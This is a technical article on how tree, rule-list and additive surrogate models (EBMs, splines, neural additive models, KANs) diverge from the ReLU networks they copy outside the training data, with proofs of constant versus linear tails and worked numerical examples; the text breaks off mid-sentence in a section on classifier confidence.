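# How tree, rule and additive surrogates diverge from ReLU networks outside the training data

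## Surrogate models, fidelity and the limits of the training data

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to reproduce the predictions of a more complicated one. The complicated model is often a neural network, and the surrogate a decision tree, a rule list or an additive model, because a person can read or plot any of these in full. Analysts use surrogates mostly on tabular data, such as patient records or loan applications, where each input is a row of named features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes the purpose of a surrogate as letting the user reason with it instead of querying the original model.

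One could train the readable model directly on the data, without the network, but it often predicts less accurately. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* compared the options on a heart-disease data set. The network classified 84.5% of test patients correctly, and an ordinary decision tree 71.0%. A tree that their algorithm, TREPAN, extracted from the network reached 81.8%, retaining most of the network's advantage over the ordinary tree.

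The other motive is finding faults. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, copied a model of diabetes risk into a tree and found an odd branch. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with a record of certain unrelated complaints, a fungal nail infection for instance, came out as low risk. A physician knew of no medical link and suggested that these patients had simply seen a doctor within the past year. (The model was a random forest, an average of many trees, but the method needs only the ability to run the model on chosen inputs, and it works the same way on networks.)

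### Networks, trees, rule lists and additive models

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes $z$, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs $\max(0, z)$. A ReLU network stacks layers of these units. A simple example with one input and one unit is $f(x) = \max(0, x - 4)$, which is 0 up to $x = 4$ and then rises with slope 1. Suppose the training data are spread evenly from 0 to 10.

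A decision tree sends each input through a series of threshold questions of the form "is feature $i$ at most $t$?" until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. In CART, the standard algorithm for growing trees, each leaf predicts a single constant, as *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) explains in its comparison of surrogate methods. A three-leaf tree for the example network predicts 0 when $x$ is at most 4, 1.5 when $x$ is between 4 and 7, and 4.5 when $x$ exceeds 7. These constants are the averages of $f$ over the three intervals.

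A rule list presents the same kind of content in a different layout: if $x > 7$, predict 4.5; otherwise, if $x > 4$, predict 1.5; otherwise predict 0. The first rule that applies gives the prediction, so each line is used only when none of the lines above it apply. This confuses some readers. When Bastani and colleagues asked graduate students which lines of a rule list mattered for patients on arthritis medication, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% for the matching question about a tree.

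A tree or rule list is a surrogate only when it approximates another model. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for sorting explanation methods, distinguishes surrogate trees from rule lists that make the prediction themselves and so need no surrogate stage.

An additive model gives each feature its own curve, called a shape function, and sums the results: $g(x) = h_0 + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots$, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. Without pair terms, it can reproduce the two-input network $\max(0, x_1 - 4) + \max(0, x_2 - 1)$ exactly, using one bent line per feature, but not $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 4)$, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) note in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* that in such a case the curves capture the best additive approximation and the rest of the interaction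 remains as a residual.

### Fitting the copy

To fit a surrogate, the analyst chooses a set of inputs, records the network's outputs on them, and trains the surrogate to match those outputs as closely as possible, without using the true labels. Tan and colleagues fitted additive surrogates to ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 512 units each. They minimised the squared difference between the network's output and the sum of the surrogate's shape functions, averaged over the training rows.

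With $f$ for the network, $g$ for the surrogate and $p$ for the distribution that supplies the inputs, the general objective is

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\ell(g(x), f(x))\big] + \lambda R(g).$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the family of permitted surrogates, such as all trees with at most 15 splits. The loss $\ell$ measures disagreement on one input, and $R$ penalises complexity with weight $\lambda$. In practice, an average over a finite sample replaces the expectation. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the same goal as faithfulness "on use set $U$" plus a simplicity term, which usefully makes the set of inputs explicit.

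Two surrogates of equal complexity that differ only where $p$ puts no probability have the same objective value, so the fitting procedure has no basis for preferring either. A surrogate's predictions in that region depend on how its model family extrapolates and on the fit nearby. In the small example, the network outputs 16 at $x = 20$ and the tree outputs 4.5, but a fit over the interval from 0 to 10 does not penalize this difference.

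Sampling extra inputs gives a surrogate only limited help outside the training data. TREPAN supplements the training rows with artificial ones, drawing each feature's value separately from an estimate of that feature's distribution in the training data, so that it considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing a split. The artificial rows contain many combinations of values that no real row has, but hardly any values outside the range already seen. TREPAN also grows the tree by expanding the node with the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node. A region that almost no input reaches therefore has a priority near zero, however badly the tree copies the network there.

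Bastani and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training data and sampled from it. A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so their $p$ technically covers the whole input space. But only about three ten-millionths of a Gaussian's mass lies more than five standard deviations above the mean, and their split criterion multiplies a region's impurity by its probability. A split that improves the surrogate only far out in the tail therefore gains almost nothing. Their convergence theorem assumes that the density is zero beyond some bound.

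A stricter alternative, which Vidal and Ferry call a faithful surrogate, must satisfy $g(x) = f(x)$ for every $x$ in the domain of interest. Researchers have built faithful surrogates for random forests, since one large enough tree can match a forest exactly. However, finding the smallest such tree is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time). A tree with finitely many constant leaves cannot match a sloping line even over a short interval, so an ordinary tree can only approximate a ReLU network.

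### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the closeness of the surrogate's outputs to the network's. For classifiers the usual measure is label agreement, the share of $n$ test inputs on which both models choose the same class:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big].$$

For numerical outputs it is

$$R^2(f, g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))},$$

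the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. A value of 1 means a perfect copy, 0 means a copy no better than always predicting the network's average, and the value can fall below zero. The three-leaf tree has a mean squared error of 0.45 over the interval from 0 to 10, the network's variance there is 3.96, and $R^2$ comes to about 0.89.

The two measures can give quite different results. If a classifier assigns class A to any output above 2, then at $x = 20$ the network (16) and the tree (4.5) both predict class A, though their outputs differ by 11.5.

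Published fidelity scores tend to be high. TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test rows across four data sets. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes surrogates that a language model wrote for 32 clinical models using only queries. The lowest mean $R^2$ was 0.923, for a neural network, although the researchers had expected the tree models to be the hardest to describe.

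For extrapolation, it matters where researchers measure fidelity. Bastani and colleagues fitted their trees on samples from the Gaussian mixture but scored fidelity on the held-out part of the original data, relabelled with the model's own outputs. On a skin-disease data set, their tree copied a neural network with an $F_1$ score (a measure of classification agreement that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.997, against 0.964 for plain CART. This score shows that the tree is an excellent copy for patients like those in the data, but it doesn't measure how closely the tree matches the network for other patients.

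Fidelity is also distinct from accuracy, which compares predictions with the true target. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a ReLU network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate's fidelity was 0.92, but its $R^2$ against the actual costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data.

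A surrogate can even match the true labels more often than it matches the network. On one of TREPAN's data sets, about stretches of DNA called promoters, the extracted tree matched the true label on 87.6% of test rows and the network's label on 85.7%. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), a study of networks that copy other networks, reports an experiment in which adding synthetic images to the fitting data raised the copy's fidelity while its test accuracy fell.

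Mairhöfer and colleagues warn that a surrogate can closely reproduce a model's predictions while relying on different variables.

### Three ways of leaving the data

"Outside the training data" covers at least three situations, which affect a surrogate differently. Ecologists, who fit models of where a species lives and then project them onto other regions or climates, distinguished two of them early. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, pointed out that most detection methods checked each variable's range separately and so missed inputs that combine ordinary values in a new way.

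A feature's **training range** is the interval between its smallest and largest values in the training data. If a model was trained on temperatures from 0 to 30 degrees, an input of 38 degrees is outside that range.

**A point can be far from the training data even when each of its features is in range.** *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) illustrates this with two strongly correlated features, whose training points lie along the diagonal of a square. Shuffling one column, a common way to measure a feature's importance, scatters the points over the whole square. Every coordinate is still between 0 and 1, but many of the shuffled points are far from any training row.

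**A fidelity score can change when only the frequencies of the inputs change**, because the score is an average over inputs. At one of the healthcare providers that Bastani and colleagues studied, 30% of patients had the diagnosis code for unspecified high blood lipids and 2% had the code for the mixed form; at another, the shares were 18% and 19%. The three-leaf tree matches its network perfectly only below 4. If new inputs fall only between 4 and 10, $R^2$ drops from 0.89 to 0.75, even though the training data covered that range.

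The term distribution shift covers all three. So does covariate shift as *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark for ecosystem models, defines it, which is any change in the distribution of the inputs. But a remedy for one kind of shift may not work for another. When only the frequencies of the inputs change, an analyst can reweight the old data to resemble the new. *Engression* (2023) describes how this fails where the training density approaches zero, because the weights there tend to infinity.

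Another common definition counts a point as extrapolation if it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains every training point. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost surely lies outside the hull, even if it comes from the same source as the training data. In that many dimensions, the definition is not much use for telling safe inputs from risky ones, because it counts nearly all inputs as extrapolation.

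The training range is less sensitive, but still affected. With 1,000 training rows and 100 independent continuous features, about 18% of new rows from the same source will fall outside the training range of at least one feature, mostly by very little. How far an input lies outside the range matters more than whether it does.

Predicting the true target outside the training data is an ill-posed problem. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) points out that without assumptions linking the old region to the new one, the target could take any value there. Comparing a surrogate with its network requires no such assumptions, because both are explicit functions that can be evaluated at any input. The gap between them can be computed whether or not either predicts the target correctly.

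The argument about constants and straight lines concerns inputs outside the training range. New combinations of feature values and changes in their frequency can also lower fidelity, sometimes badly, but they keep every feature inside a bounded box. On that box, a ReLU network's outputs are bounded because the network is continuous, and a tree predicts only finitely many values. The gap between them is therefore bounded too. For the three-leaf tree, it is at most 1.5, however often each input occurs. Outside the box, the gap can grow without limit, because a tree or rule list keeps predicting a constant while the network continues along a line.

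## How trees, rule lists and additive models predict beyond the data

The one-feature, three-leaf tree in the running example predicts 4.5 at both $x = 20$ and $x = 2{,}000$, because its last leaf holds every input above 7. With many features, an input can leave the data in any direction and cross several thresholds on the way, so it takes a short proof to show that the prediction still eventually stops changing.

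A ray consists of the points $x + tv$, where $x$ is a starting point, $v$ is a direction, and $t$ grows from zero. If $v = (1, 0, 2)$, then for each unit increase in $t$, the first feature rises by 1, the second stays constant, and the third rises by 2.

### Why a tree ends in a constant

Each split tests whether one feature $j$ is at most a threshold $s$. On the ray, that feature has the value $x_j + t v_j$, so the test holds when

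$$x_j + t v_j \le s.$$

If $v_j = 0$, the result of the test does not depend on $t$, so it is the same along the whole ray. If $v_j > 0$, the test holds up to $t = (s - x_j)/v_j$ and fails after that. If $v_j < 0$, it fails before that value and holds from then on. If the value is negative, the ray never reaches it and the result stays the same. The result of a test therefore changes at most once along the ray.

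Along a ray, the test outcomes in a tree with $K$ splits change at most $K$ times in total. Between changes, the input follows the same path to the same leaf, so the prediction also changes at most $K$ times and is constant after the last change. No smaller bound holds in general. The example tree has two splits, and along the ray running right from 0, its prediction changes twice, at 4 and at 7.

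Tree-growing algorithms usually put their thresholds between values that occur in the data. In a random forest, the candidates are the midpoints between neighbouring samples, as Numata and Tanaka explain in *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020). All thresholds on a feature then lie inside its training range, so on a ray that starts inside the data, no test on a feature changes after that feature leaves its range. The proof therefore also shows that the prediction is constant once all the moving features have left their ranges. Before that, it can still change. For example, a patient's blood pressure may already be far above anything in the data while their age is still rising through its training range and crossing thresholds.

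If no component of $v$ is zero, a tree's prediction far enough along the ray depends only on the signs of those components. The test $x_j \le s$ eventually fails when $v_j > 0$ and eventually holds when $v_j < 0$, whatever the threshold and the starting point. A tree over two features therefore has at most four final predictions on such rays, one for each combination of signs, even if it has 500 leaves. When $v_j = 0$, feature $j$ keeps its starting value, which can still affect the prediction.

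The same argument covers splits on a weighted sum of features, since $w \cdot (x + tv)$ is also a straight-line function of $t$ and crosses a threshold at most once. TREPAN's splits can require at least $m$ out of $n$ conditions to hold, in which case $K$ has to count the individual conditions instead of the splits. The argument fails if a test's result keeps changing as $t$ grows. For example, a tree that splits on the hour of the day, computed from a running time stamp, changes its prediction every day.

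Numata and Tanaka found in one-dimensional tests that the constant a random forest predicts beyond the data is the value of the nearest group of training samples. How close this constant is to the value at the edge of the data depends on the width of that group. In the running example, the last leaf covers 7 to 10 and predicts 4.5, while the network outputs 6 at the edge. A deeper tree has a narrower last leaf, so its constant is closer to 6, but not above it.

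### Rule lists and the default rule

In a rule list, each condition joins one or more threshold tests with "and". If the list contains $M$ tests, their answers change at most $M$ times in total along a ray. After the last change, each condition stays true or stays false, so the prediction always comes from the first rule whose condition is true, or from the default if there is none. A rule list therefore has a constant tail for the same reason as a tree.

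If a feature keeps increasing or decreasing as the input moves away from the training data, a rule that limits it on both sides, such as "if $4 < x \le 7$", eventually becomes false. If every rule in the list limits such a feature in this way, the list's default rule supplies the prediction for the whole far region, even though its value came only from the training rows that no other rule covered.

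In the running example, the rule list given earlier predicts 4.5 for every $x$ above 7. A second list predicts 0 if $x \le 4$, 4.5 if $7 < x \le 10$, and 1.5 otherwise. The two lists agree at every point from 0 to 10, so both have an $R^2$ of 0.89 against the network, and any other fidelity score computed on the data is also the same for both. At $x = 20$, however, the first list predicts 4.5 and the second predicts 1.5, while the network outputs 16. A tree whose thresholds all lie between data values must predict the same value at 20 as at 10, because none of its splits can separate the two points.

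### Forests and boosted trees

An ensemble adds or averages the outputs of many trees. The input eventually stays in one leaf of each tree, so the ensemble's output becomes constant after at most as many changes as its trees have splits in total. Forests and boosted ensembles differ in the values this constant can take.

A regression forest averages its trees, and each leaf holds an average of training responses. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, write the result as

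$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\, y_i, \qquad w_i(x) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x) = 1.$$

The weight $w_i(x)$ depends on how often training row $i$ shares a leaf with $x$. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the values it averages or fall below the smallest, so

$$\min_i y_i \le g(x) \le \max_i y_i$$

at every input, near or far. A single regression tree obeys the same bound. When the forest is a surrogate, the $y_i$ are the network's outputs on the fitting inputs. A forest that copies the example network on the interval from 0 to 10 can never output more than 6.

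Boosting builds its trees one after another, and each new tree fits what the earlier ones left unexplained:

$$F(x) = F_0 + \nu \sum_{m=1}^{M} h_m(x).$$

Here $F_0$ is a starting constant, $\nu$ the learning rate and $h_m$ the $m$-th tree. Each tree has finitely many leaf values, so $F$ lies between $F_0 + \nu \sum_m \min h_m$ and $F_0 + \nu \sum_m \max h_m$, where the minimum and maximum are over the leaf values of $h_m$. This interval is usually wider than the range of the training responses. The leaves hold corrections, and an input unlike any training row can receive large corrections from several trees at once.

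*EBM Internals*, part of the documentation for the software library InterpretML, gives an example in which an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a boosted model with one lookup table per feature, is fitted to three rows. Each row has two features, a country and a number. The response is 450 for Peru with 7.0, 550 for Fiji with 8.0, and 350 for Peru with 9.0. The fitted model starts at 450, then adds 84.55 for Fiji or subtracts 42.28 for Peru. It also adds 42.28 if the number is below 7.5, adds 15.45 if it is between 7.5 and 8.5, and subtracts 57.72 if it is 8.5 or higher. These scores reproduce all three responses.

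The data contain no row for Fiji with 7.0, although both values occur separately. The EBM predicts $450 + 84.55 + 42.28 = 576.83$ there, well above the largest response in the data, 550. A forest could not predict a value that high. The EBM cannot predict anything higher, because this sum already uses its largest score for each feature.

### Soft trees saturate

Making a tree's splits gradual instead of abrupt does not remove the constant tail. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) designed a tree with gradual splits for use as a surrogate. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45% test accuracy when trained on the true labels, and 96.76% when trained on targets that combined the labels with a neural network's predictions. The network itself reached 99.21%.

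In such a tree, each inner node $i$ has a weight vector $w_i$ and a constant $b_i$. An input takes the right-hand branch with probability

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta (w_i \cdot x + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The positive number $\beta$ controls how sharp the split is. The probability $P^\ell(x)$ of reaching leaf $\ell$ is the product of the branch probabilities along the path to it. Each leaf holds a fixed distribution $Q^\ell$ over the classes. The output is either the average of the leaf distributions, weighted by $P^\ell(x)$, or the distribution of the most probable leaf. Frosst and Hinton mostly use the most probable leaf because it gives a shorter explanation.

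Along a ray, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is

$$\beta (w_i \cdot x + b_i) + t\, \beta\, (w_i \cdot v).$$

Along the ray, the input to gate $i$ grows without limit if $w_i \cdot v > 0$, so $p_i$ tends to 1. If $w_i \cdot v < 0$, $p_i$ tends to 0. For a typical direction, $w_i \cdot v$ is nonzero at every node, so each gate tends to send all the probability one way. One leaf's path probability then tends to 1, and the weighted average tends to that leaf's distribution. Convergence is fast, because $\sigma(z)$ differs from its limit by less than $e^{-|z|}$. If the tree outputs the distribution of the most probable leaf instead of the average, the prediction is exactly constant once this leaf's probability passes one half, because that probability only rises along the ray and no other leaf can overtake it.

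If $w_i \cdot v = 0$ at some node, that gate keeps its starting value along the whole ray. The weighted average still tends to a constant, but the constant may combine the values of several leaves. Such directions lie on finitely many hyperplanes through the origin, so a direction drawn at random misses them with probability one, and the output along its ray levels off at the value of a single leaf.

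For example, one gate $\sigma(x - 7)$ might have a left leaf that gives class A a probability of 0.2 and a right leaf that gives it 0.9. The averaged output for class A is 0.867 at $x = 10$ and 0.899998 at $x = 20$. As $x$ increases further, the output rises by less than 0.000002.

Frosst and Hinton added a penalty that encourages each node to use both branches equally, because a gate that saturates during training, sending nearly every input one way, has almost no gradient to learn from. The penalty averages over the training inputs, so it doesn't constrain how a gate behaves far from them.

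### Additive models: one tail per feature

For an additive model, the prediction along a ray is

$$g(x + tv) = h_0 + \sum_j h_j(x_j + t v_j).$$

Each shape function depends on one feature, so the question about the whole model breaks up into questions about single curves. Suppose that $h_j$ ends with slope $a_j$ on the far right and slope $c_j$ on the far left. The asymptotic slope of the model, meaning the rate at which its output changes per unit of $t$ far out along the ray, is then

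$$\sum_{j:\, v_j > 0} a_j v_j + \sum_{j:\, v_j < 0} c_j v_j.$$

How an additive surrogate extrapolates depends on the form of its shape functions. If they all end flat, the prediction eventually becomes constant as inputs move away from the data, like a tree's. If some end in a slope, the prediction generally continues to change linearly, though even a model with the right slope for each feature can miss the effect of interactions far from the data.

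### Explainable boosting machines

Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are additive models in which each feature's contribution stays constant beyond the range of the training data. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes how the algorithm boosts trees on one feature at a time, cycling through the features at a low learning rate. The trees for one feature add up to a step function, which the software stores as a table. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, a 2025 application to satellite images, also describes a lookup table, with ranges of input values as the keys and scores as the stored values.

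In the three-row example, the numerical feature has cut points at 7.5 and 8.5, which define three bins. The documentation shows the outer bins with infinite ends, so the first contains every value below 7.5 and the third contains every value from 8.5 up. Inputs of 9.0 and 9,000 therefore both receive the score $-57.72$. The software keeps a separate bin for categories that did not occur in training, so a row from Vietnam gets a score of 0 for its country. It has no such bin for numbers beyond the training range, which take the score of the outermost bin.

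Pair terms do not change this. PiML's *Explainable Boosting Machines*, the guide to another library that wraps the same software, explains that each interaction comes from trees of depth two, with one cut on one feature and two on the other, and that all shape functions of an EBM are piecewise constant. Every cut point is a threshold test, so the proof for trees also applies here. For a classifier, a fixed function turns the sum into a probability, so a constant sum gives a constant probability.

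Using more bins makes the surrogate more accurate inside the data range but helps little beyond it. PiML gives 256 as the default maximum number of bins per feature. Suppose an EBM uses 256 equal-width bins between 0 and 10 and predicts the example network's average in each one. Its $R^2$ on that interval is about 0.99998, compared with 0.89 for the three-leaf tree. It predicts about 5.98 in the last bin and for every $x$ above 10. At $x = 20$ its error is 10.02, not much better than the tree's 11.5, and both errors grow by 1 for every further unit of $x$.

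### Splines

A spline is a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly at points called knots. Smooth additive models usually use cubic splines, whose pieces have degree three. How these splines extend beyond the data depends on a convention that the analyst may not have chosen deliberately.

A natural cubic spline is by definition a straight line beyond its first and last knots. If the last knot is at $\kappa$, then for every $u > \kappa$

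$$h(u) = h(\kappa) + h'(\kappa)(u - \kappa),$$

so its asymptotic slope is the slope it has at the last knot. The definition is less arbitrary than it looks. Suppose that an analyst chooses the curve that minimises the squared error plus a multiple of $\int h''(u)^2\,du$, a penalty on bending. Beyond the last data point, bending adds to the penalty and cannot reduce the error, so the best curve is straight there.

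Other cubic splines do not have this property. In the widely used Python library scikit-learn, *SplineTransformer* converts each feature into a set of spline functions, to which an analyst can then fit a linear model. Its documentation lists five options for inputs beyond the knots, and the default, "constant", holds each function at its value at the edge. An additive model with this default is smooth inside the data and has the same flat tail as an EBM outside it.

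To see how much the option matters, suppose that a cubic spline fitted to the example network has the correct value of 6 and the correct slope of 1 at $x = 10$. The fit has left a slight curvature there, with a second derivative of 0.1 and a third derivative of 0.02. Three of the options give the following predictions.

| Option | Rule beyond the last knot | At $x = 20$ | At $x = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
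| constant (default) | hold the edge value | 6 | 6 |
| linear | continue with the edge slope | 16 | 96 |
| continue | extend the last cubic piece | 24.3 | 2,931 |
| (example network) | | 16 | 96 |

The "linear" option matches the network here only because the edge slope happens to be exactly right. "Continue" turns a curvature too small to notice on a plot into an error of 2,835. "Periodic" repeats the curve, which suits a feature such as the day of the year. "Error" stops with a message, which may well be the least misleading of the five options for a surrogate.

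Some models mix conventions. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, built an additive model with pair terms that combines splines at several resolutions. The formulas first scale each feature to lie between $-1$ and 1 and then clip its position before evaluating the splines, so the spline terms hold their edge values. The model also contains plain terms $w_i x_i$ and $w_{ij} x_i x_j$, however, and these have no clipping. On a ray, the product expands to

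$$(x_i + t v_i)(x_j + t v_j) = x_i x_j + t\,(x_i v_j + x_j v_i) + t^2 v_i v_j.$$

The prediction eventually grows with the square of the distance unless the weights on the $t^2$ terms vanish or cancel. The training loss includes a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, which weakens this growth but doesn't rule it out.

The same study is one of the few recent ones to test additive models under distribution shift. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut connected regions out of the interior of tabular data sets, trained on the rest and tested inside those holes. An evolutionary search chose the holes so that a simple model would predict badly in them. On 18 of 22 data sets, $R^2$ fell less from ordinary held-out rows to the holes for their model than for LightGBM, a boosted-tree library. The average advantage was 0.247, with a 95% interval from 0.048 to 0.488.

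Two data sets, on laptop prices and treasury rates, account for about 60% of that average, and the median advantage is only about 0.12. More importantly, the holes lie within the data, so the spline has training points on both sides, and the scores measure accuracy on the true target. The result supports using smooth curves to fill gaps, although some fitted curves bend sharply in stretches without any data. It provides no evidence about how the clipped splines or the product terms behave beyond the range of the data.

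### Neural additive models

A neural additive model uses a small neural network for each shape function. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) formalises it as $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n) + \beta_0$, where each $f_i$ is a ReLU network with a single input. Such a network computes a continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces, because adding such functions or applying $\max(0, \cdot)$ to one gives another of the same kind. The outermost pieces extend indefinitely, so each shape function continues along a straight line, and the slope formula for additive models applies with $a_j$ and $c_j$ equal to the slopes of those pieces.

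The linear tail of a ReLU subnetwork can begin beyond the edge of the training data. A tree's thresholds and a spline's knots normally lie inside the training range, but a ReLU network's kinks can lie outside it. If a subnetwork trained on values up to 10 has a kink at 14, its slope at 10 differs from the slope of its tail. Extrapolating from a plot of the shape function over the training range can therefore give the wrong tail.

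A more serious qualification is that neural additive models may not use ordinary ReLU units. *Neural Additive Models* (2020), which introduced the method, reports that ordinary ReLU networks had trouble learning jagged curves, such as those with jumps in medical data. It proposes "exp-centered" (ExU) units instead, which compute $\phi\big(e^{w}(x - b)\big)$ with trainable $w$ and $b$, so that a modest change in $w$ can make a unit very steep. For $\phi$, it recommends ReLU-$n$, which is $\max(0, \cdot)$ capped at $n$.

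The cap can make the tail flat. With $w = 2$, $b = 9$ and $n = 1$, a unit outputs 0 up to $x = 9$, climbs to 1 at about $x = 9.14$ and stays at 1. If every unit that takes the feature as input is of this type, then beyond the last of these climbs the later layers receive constant inputs, and the shape function is flat. A neural additive model in this original form therefore extrapolates like an EBM. On MIMIC-II, a set of intensive-care records, models with ExU units and models with standard units had nearly the same AUC (a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases), about 0.829, so the AUC does not show which tail a model has.

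A later variant, *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026), keeps the ExU units but replaces the capped ReLU with a smooth function, either Mish or SiLU. The SiLU, $z/(1 + e^{-z})$, is almost exactly $z$ for large positive $z$ and almost exactly 0 for large negative $z$, so the curves are no longer forced to flatten at the ends and instead approach straight lines.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

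Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) extend splines to networks with several layers. Each connection has its own trainable curve, and each unit adds up the outputs of the curves that feed into it. A KAN with a single layer and one output is an additive model. KANs are natural candidates for surrogates because people are interested in reading these curves.

In the standard version, as *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) sets it out, the curve on a connection is

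$$\phi(x) = w_b\, \mathrm{SiLU}(x) + w_s\, \mathrm{spline}(x).$$

The spline part is a weighted sum of B-splines, bump-shaped functions that are each zero outside a few neighbouring knot intervals. The SiLU part is there to make training easier. *InKAN* (Mysore, 2026) points out that the spline part vanishes beyond the last bump, while the SiLU part can remain active. A one-layer KAN therefore has a slope of $w_b$ on the far right of each feature and zero on the far left.

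Neither slope has to match the curve's slope inside the data, because training only fits the sum of the two parts. Suppose that a one-layer KAN copies the example network on the interval from 0 to 10 with five knot intervals and cubic pieces, and that $w_b = 0.3$. At $x = 10$ the curve correctly outputs 6, with 3 from the SiLU part and 3 from the spline part. The last bump ends at $x = 16$, three intervals past the edge, where the prediction has fallen to 4.8. Beyond that point the prediction rises linearly by 0.3 per unit, reaching 6 again at $x = 20$, where the network outputs 16.

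The interval where the spline part works is also a software setting and need not match the training range. In Mysore's regression tests, the inputs came from a standard normal distribution and the default knots covered only $-1$ to 1, which leaves out about a third of such inputs. Widening the interval to cover $-3$ to 3 substantially improved the fit on the affected functions. With several layers, the problem recurs inside the network because each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Gaonkar et al. (2026), in *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, observed layer outputs beyond the standard interval and noted that a layer then behaves much like an ordinary SiLU activation. They widen the knot interval during training whenever an input falls outside it.

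*A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes a different remedy, which applies a tanh function after each hidden layer to keep the values between $-1$ and 1, inside the range of the knots. Although chosen for numerical convenience, the tanh also changes the tail from linear to constant. Along a ray, each output of the first layer either grows without limit or approaches a constant, so after the tanh it approaches a constant. Because the remaining layers are continuous, the final output does too.

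Direct measurements of KAN extrapolation are scarce. In *Rational ANOVA Networks*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained several models on $f(x) = 1/(1 + 25x^2)$ between $-1$ and 1 and tested them as far as $\pm 2.5$. Outside the training interval, the mean squared error was 0.11 for a ReLU network and 0.45 for a spline KAN, although the KAN was more accurate inside it. Their own model, built from ratios of polynomials, had an error of about $10^{-7}$ both inside and outside, but it had an advantage because the target is itself a ratio of polynomials. The paper attributes the KAN's error to polynomial oscillation near the boundary, but this explanation fits poorly because the KAN's spline part vanishes beyond its knots.

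The target falls from 0.038 at $x = 1$ to 0.006 at $x = 2.5$. A model that held the edge value of 0.038, which the test's table of results does not include, would have a mean squared error below 0.0011, about a hundredth of the ReLU network's. The constant tail of a tree or an EBM would therefore have predicted this target far better than the network's straight line, though it would have been a poor copy of the network.

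## How ReLU networks predict beyond the data

Far enough from the data, a ReLU network's prediction follows a straight line instead of staying constant. This follows from the architecture, so it holds for any weights, trained or random. Training determines where the line begins and how steep it is.

### Every ray ends in one linear region

For a given input, each hidden unit is either active and outputs $z$, or inactive and outputs 0. Across all inputs with the same active units, the network only multiplies by weights and adds, layer after layer. On such a set of inputs, called a linear region, it therefore equals one linear function plus a constant:

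$$f(x) = Vx + a,$$

where $V$ and $a$ depend on which units are active. Each of the $N$ hidden units contributes one linear inequality to the definition of the region, so the region is convex: it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. At most $2^N$ combinations of active units exist, so the number of regions is finite.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove what this means for a ray. A convex region meets a ray in one unbroken stretch, so a ray that has left a region cannot return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must at some point enter one and stay there. From then on,

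$$f(x + tv) = (Vx + a) + (Vv)\,t = \alpha + \beta t.$$

Their lemma covers rays from the origin, but the argument works for rays from any point. The argument also covers convolutional layers, residual connections, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLUs, which output a small multiple of $z$ instead of 0 when $z$ is negative. It does not cover layer normalisation, which divides a layer's values by their spread and can make predictions level off.

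The asymptotic slope $\beta$ has a simple formula. Because $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$ for positive $c$, dividing the input and every bias (the constant added in each unit) by $t$ divides the output by $t$. So $f(x+tv)/t$ is the output of the same network at $v + x/t$ with all its biases divided by $t$. As $t$ grows, $x/t$ and the biases vanish, which leaves

$$\beta = f_0(v),$$

where $f_0$ is the network with every bias set to zero. The slope depends on the direction but not on the starting point.

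For the running example, $f(x) = \max(0, x - 4)$, the formula gives $f_0(v) = \max(0, v)$, so the slope is 1 to the right and 0 to the left. For $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 4)$, the slope is 1 along $(1, 0)$, 2 along $(1, 1)$ and 0 along $(1, -1)$. A ReLU network can therefore have a flat tail in some directions and a steep one in others.

### Classifiers become certain

A network that chooses among $K$ classes computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Far along a ray, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha_k + \beta_k t$, and its probability is

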